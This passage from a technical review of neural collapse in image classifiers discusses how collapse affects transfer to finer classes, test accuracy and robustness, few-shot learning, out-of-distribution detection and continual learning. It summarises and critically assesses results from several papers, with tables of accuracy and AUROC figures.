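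Something other than the loss must therefore give similar images similar embeddings. The architecture can help, and so can augmentation, since altered versions of similar images may resemble one another. When Chen and colleagues removed augmentation, accuracy on the finer classes fell by 35.4 percentage points. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a compressed version, together with a classification loss. They then added the autoencoder's compressed representation to the contrastive embedding.

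The table shows accuracy on finer classes after training on broad ones. The loss for every network, including the self-supervised one, had a cross-entropy term for the broad labels. The first row is the approximate highest accuracy possible if the embeddings encoded only the broad class.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 20 to 100 | MNIST, 2 to 10 | TinyImageNet, 67 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
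| Limit under full collapse | 20% | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% | 95.4% | 43.9% |
| Self-supervised | 77.6% | 60.5% | 98.4% | 44.9% |
| Supervised + self-supervised | 77.6% | 55.7% | 98.6% | 46.1% |
| Supervised + class-conditional | 77.1% | 58.7% | 98.5% | 45.8% |
| The same + autoencoder | 79.1% | 65.0% | 99.0% | 49.6% |

The class-conditional term helped most on CIFAR-10, where each broad class contains four or six kinds of object. On CIFAR-100, it improved on the supervised loss by only 2.6 points, and the ordinary mixture didn't improve on it at all. The autoencoder added more than the class-conditional term on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which supports the view that spread is useful only if it reflects the content of the images.

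A newer method prevents collapse in networks trained with cross-entropy. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, scale the encoder's embeddings to length 1 and add a multiple of the following term to the loss:

−average of log(distance to the nearest other embedding in the batch)

The term becomes infinite if two embeddings coincide, so it rules out exact collapse without using labels. Halving all the distances adds 0.69 to it, no matter how small they already are. Like the contrastive terms, it does not specify which images should be neighbours.

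Harun and colleagues apply this term only to the encoder, and add later layers with a fixed simplex structure that encourages collapse. They use the encoder's embeddings for transfer, and the whole network to classify images and detect unfamiliar ones. They chose this design after comparing the layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, where more collapsed layers were better for detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for transfer (−0.60). Layers at different depths differ in other ways too, so the correlations alone don't show that collapse caused either effect.

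## Effects on new data

Papyan and colleagues proposed that neural collapse helps a network classify new images and makes it more robust to adversarial examples. Their evidence is that test accuracy and robustness usually kept improving after the networks had fitted their training data, while the representations of each class were still converging to their mean.

### Accuracy and robustness in the terminal phase

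The table gives their 21 networks' test accuracy in per cent at the first epoch with zero training error and at the last epoch. The change in percentage points is in brackets.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 (+0.16) | 99.32 → 99.71 (+0.39) | 99.65 → 99.70 (+0.05) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 (+0.39) | 93.29 → 93.64 (+0.35) | 94.18 → 94.35 (+0.17) |
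| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 (+0.71) | 94.64 → 95.70 (+1.06) | 95.87 → 95.93 (+0.06) |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 (+0.80) | 88.72 → 89.44 (+0.72) | 91.14 → 91.19 (+0.05) |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 (+0.82) | 66.19 → 66.21 (+0.02) | 77.19 → 76.56 (−0.63) |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 (+2.85) | 69.99 → 70.24 (+0.25) | 67.79 → 70.81 (+3.02) |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 (+2.86) | 65.41 → 64.45 (−0.96) | 65.04 → 62.38 (−2.66) |

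Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks. The median change was 0.35 points and the mean was 0.50, but three networks gained nearly three points each, and the rest averaged only 0.1. Accuracy fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet. Within-class spread also fell in these three networks during training, so contraction does not guarantee better accuracy.

Each network was chosen for having the best final test accuracy, usually out of 25 runs, and this favours the last epoch. Suppose all 25 runs were equally accurate at both times, except that chance shifted each final accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The best run would then show an average gain of about 0.4 percentage points, even though the training in between had improved nothing.

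The learning rate also dropped tenfold twice during each run. A lower learning rate makes the weights fluctuate less from batch to batch, which often raises test accuracy by itself. Weight decay also acts throughout training. Comparing two epochs of one run cannot separate these effects from the effect of tighter classes.

Papyan and colleagues measured robustness on 100 test images for each network. They used DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted class, and divided the length of this change by the length of the image. Between the point where training error reached zero and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the average gain. The ratio may also overstate robustness, because DeepFool relies on linear approximations and can miss smaller changes.

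A more direct test is to prevent collapse and see whether accuracy suffers. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Han and colleagues described earlier, accuracy did not suffer, although the ratio of within-class spread to the distance between class means rose for most of training and the class means moved away from a simplex. The experiment covers only one network and one dataset, but it is better evidence about cause than the 2020 table.

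Collapse does not guarantee good generalisation either. It also occurs when networks are trained on random labels, where no classifier can beat chance on new data. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) therefore concludes that the presence of collapse does not show whether a network generalises.

Han and colleagues find one indirect way in which collapse could help. They prove that in a fully collapsed network, the loss becomes flat with respect to the last layer's weights as those weights grow. The flatness requires this growth. For ten classes whose means lie at distance 1 from the global mean, their upper limit on the measure of sharpness falls from about 90 when the weight vectors have length 5 to 0.00009 when they have length 20, even though the classes are equally collapsed in both cases.

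### Training collapse and test collapse

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, define collapse separately for training and test data. In each case the training set is fixed and training continues without limit:

- **Train collapse:** NC1 on the training samples, with a different point for each class.
- **Weak test collapse:** every new input converges to one of C points, though possibly the wrong one.
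- **Strong test collapse:** every new input converges to the point of its most probable class.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic because its definition must hold for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would give the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is easier to achieve, for example by adding layers that replace each embedding with a code for the predicted class. These layers leave every prediction unchanged, including the wrong ones, so weak test collapse does not imply good accuracy.

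Hui and colleagues measured the trace ratio on training and test images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. They trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs for 80,000 steps, well past the point where training error reached zero. The test ratio stayed far above the training ratio in every case and never became negligible. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they also tested weak collapse by measuring distances to k-means cluster centres instead of class means. This ratio was lower but did not approach zero.

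Classification errors alone can keep the strong ratio high. Suppose a ten-class network puts every test image exactly on one of the training class means, which form a simplex, but sends a fraction ε of each class to the wrong means, spread evenly over the other nine. The test ratio is then

1/(1 − 10ε/9)² − 1

or 0.27 at an error rate of 10%. The weak ratio would be zero, because it does not depend on which point an image reaches. The result with k-means is therefore the better evidence that new images really do scatter.

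Training and test collapse can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the final test ratio fell but the final training ratio rose. A similar experiment on Fashion-MNIST had the same result. More images improve generalisation, but they also give the network more points to bring together before training stops. Because the size of the training set affects both ratios, this result does not show that training collapse harms accuracy.

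They also trained networks on merged classes, such as odd and even digits, and then fine-tuned saved checkpoints on finer labels. The more collapsed checkpoints were less accurate after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the loss of finer distinctions described earlier. The checkpoints come from different stages of training, so they may also differ in other ways.

### Learning new classes from a few examples

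Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach a more favourable conclusion for few-shot learning, in which a network trained on many source classes is used to help classify new classes from a few labelled examples. The encoder stays fixed, and only a new classifier is trained on its embeddings.

Tight classes would make this easier. If a new class has variance v, the average of n examples misses the true class mean by an average squared distance of v/n. When v is small compared with the squared distance to other classes, even one example locates the class well enough. Galanti and colleagues therefore measure, for each pair of classes,

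V = (v₁ + v₂)/(2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

For a simplex with many classes, V is about half the trace ratio.

They prove that V for new samples of two source classes is at most its value on the training samples plus terms that usually shrink as one over the square root of the number of samples per class. A second bound covers new classes drawn from the same distribution as the source classes. Its additional terms shrink as the number of source classes grows, provided the network keeps all possible classes a minimum distance apart. In the follow-up *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning via Neural Collapse*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) relax what they describe as "several unrealistic assumptions" in the earlier analysis.

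A third bound connects V to accuracy. For k new classes with n examples each, a classifier that chooses the nearest estimated class mean has an expected error of at most

16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n)

With five classes and five examples of each, the error bound is 76.8V. Random guessing has an error of 80%, so the bound is informative only if V is below about 0.01. The bound is much tighter if the embeddings of each class are spread evenly in all directions.

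Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 source classes from four image datasets. V fell during training on the training images, on new images of the source classes and on new classes. For new classes, it remained relatively large on every dataset except EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Even so, a simple linear classifier using the embeddings reached 72.0% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with five new classes and five examples of each, where guessing would give 20%.

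Training on more source classes lowered V on new classes and improved few-shot accuracy. But it usually raised V on the source classes, because the original task was harder, so the networks with the lowest V on the source classes were not the ones that transferred best. Adding classes also makes the training images more varied, which could improve the embeddings independently of collapse.

Galanti and colleagues also compared networks late in training, between epochs 90 and 100, with networks from the first 60 epochs that they chose for accuracy on new images of the source classes. The earlier networks had higher few-shot accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. These comparisons do not include V, but they show no benefit from the last stage of contraction.

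Galanti and colleagues found that spread in new data falls during training, and Hui and colleagues found that it levels off well above zero. These findings are compatible. Galanti's bounds go to zero only as the amount of data grows, whereas Hui's definition requires collapse with a fixed amount of data. The downstream tasks also differ, since splitting an old class into subclasses requires variation within that class, while learning new classes requires embeddings that keep those classes apart.

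Later work suggests that collapse and good transfer could occur together because both depend on how smoothly the network maps its inputs. Munn and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, study geometric complexity, which is roughly how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in the input. They find that training choices that affect this quantity also affect collapse, including on new classes, and that lower complexity favours few-shot performance.

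### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on animals will still choose an animal label for a photograph of a car. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise such inputs, and tight classes suggest a simple method: reject an input whose embedding is far from every class mean. The widely used Mahalanobis detector measures this distance relative to the spread within classes:

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

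The detector takes the smallest value over all classes. If the classes had collapsed completely, Σ_W would be zero and have no inverse, so the detector works only if some spread within the classes remains.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the distances to the other classes. A familiar image should be close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances should vary a lot from class to class. If ten class means of length 1 form a simplex, an embedding exactly on one of them has a squared distance of 0 to that mean and 2.22 to each of the other nine, so the variance is 0.44. An embedding of length 1 at right angles to all ten means has a squared distance of 2 to each, so the variance is zero. This is the variance across classes for one input, not the variance of inputs within a class.

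The standard score for detectors is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50%. Averaged over three ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the new detector scored 88.6%, and the best earlier Mahalanobis method scored 87.8%. A 2025 detector by Liu and Qin, which compares the angle of an embedding with its predicted class's weight vector, scored 83.9%, or 85.2% when it also used the embedding's length. The variance across classes scored only 59.9% alone, so it is useful mainly as an addition to the nearest distance.

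The theory behind the method assumes that every familiar input lies closer to its own class mean than to any other. If that were true, classifying new images by the nearest class mean would produce no errors, but with ImageNet networks it does. Kim and Yoon found a smaller gain in the network whose 768 dimensions are too few for a simplex of a thousand classes, 0.3 points compared with 1.2 for the other two networks. Three networks are not enough to show that the number of dimensions caused the difference.

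Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, look for a signal in what remains when collapse is incomplete. They remove from each embedding h the part that lies along the weight vector w of the predicted class, which leaves the residual

r = h − (h·w/‖w‖²) w

For each class, the method averages the residuals of some training images. It then scores a new input by the cosine between the input's residual and the average residual of its predicted class. The full detector adds this score to the energy score, a measure of the network's confidence computed from all its class scores. The table compares AUROC in per cent.

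| Training data | Network | Energy only | Residual only | Both | Best of 16 other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40-2 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.6 |

The combination always beat either part alone. It had the best average result of all the methods, although another detector was clearly better on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, about 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the average residuals. The method was weaker on unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training classes, such as CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 network.

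The detector depends on class means that are not parallel to their weight vectors. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute the signal to within-class variation that survives collapse, but in their formula, deviations from a class mean average to zero and so contribute nothing to the average residual. They only make the direction that the residuals share harder to see. In the earlier example with a vertical gap, class A has the residuals (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which cancel and leave no direction to compare with. If both members were instead at (1, 0.5), the class would have no internal variance, yet both residuals would be (0, 0.5) and the cosine would be 1.

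### Learning tasks in sequence

Networks that learn several tasks one after another often forget the earlier ones. A common remedy is replay, which stores some old images in a buffer and mixes them into later training. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained ResNets and vision transformers on sequences of ten tasks from CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a dataset of bird species. They measured accuracy on old tasks both with the network's own classifier and with a new linear classifier fitted to the frozen embeddings.

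A small replay buffer was enough to keep the old classes separable in the embeddings, but the network's own classifier needed a much larger one to tell them apart. This gap closed only when the buffer contained nearly all the old data, though the gap was much smaller in networks with a separate classifier for each task. Pretrained networks lost hardly any separability, even with little replay.

Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to collapse on the buffer. Suppose the stored images of two classes have collapsed to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while other images of these classes lie 0.5 above or below those points. A classifier that uses the sign of x + 3y gets every stored image right, but it misclassifies an image of the first class at (1, −0.5), where the score is −0.5. The stored images don't vary vertically, so training on them wouldn't correct this error.

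They tested this explanation by computing linear classifiers directly from class means and covariances. Replacing the true means with those of the buffer reduced accuracy, because the buffer means were too long. When they also used the buffer's covariance, accuracy fell below that of the network. Some of this loss would occur without collapse, since a few images are not enough to estimate the full covariance of a class. Collapse increases the loss by removing even the variation among the representations of those few images.

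Without replay, the forgotten classes behaved like unfamiliar inputs. Soon after a new task began, the means of the old classes had almost no component left in the directions that separate the current classes, only a component at right angles to them. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions about late training, that weight decay shrinks this remaining component by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay.

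The remainder can shrink slowly. With the paper's CIFAR-100 settings of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, training for 200 epochs on a task of 5,000 images in batches of 64 would shrink it by only about 14%. A new linear classifier could therefore still find differences between old classes that the network's own classifier no longer uses.
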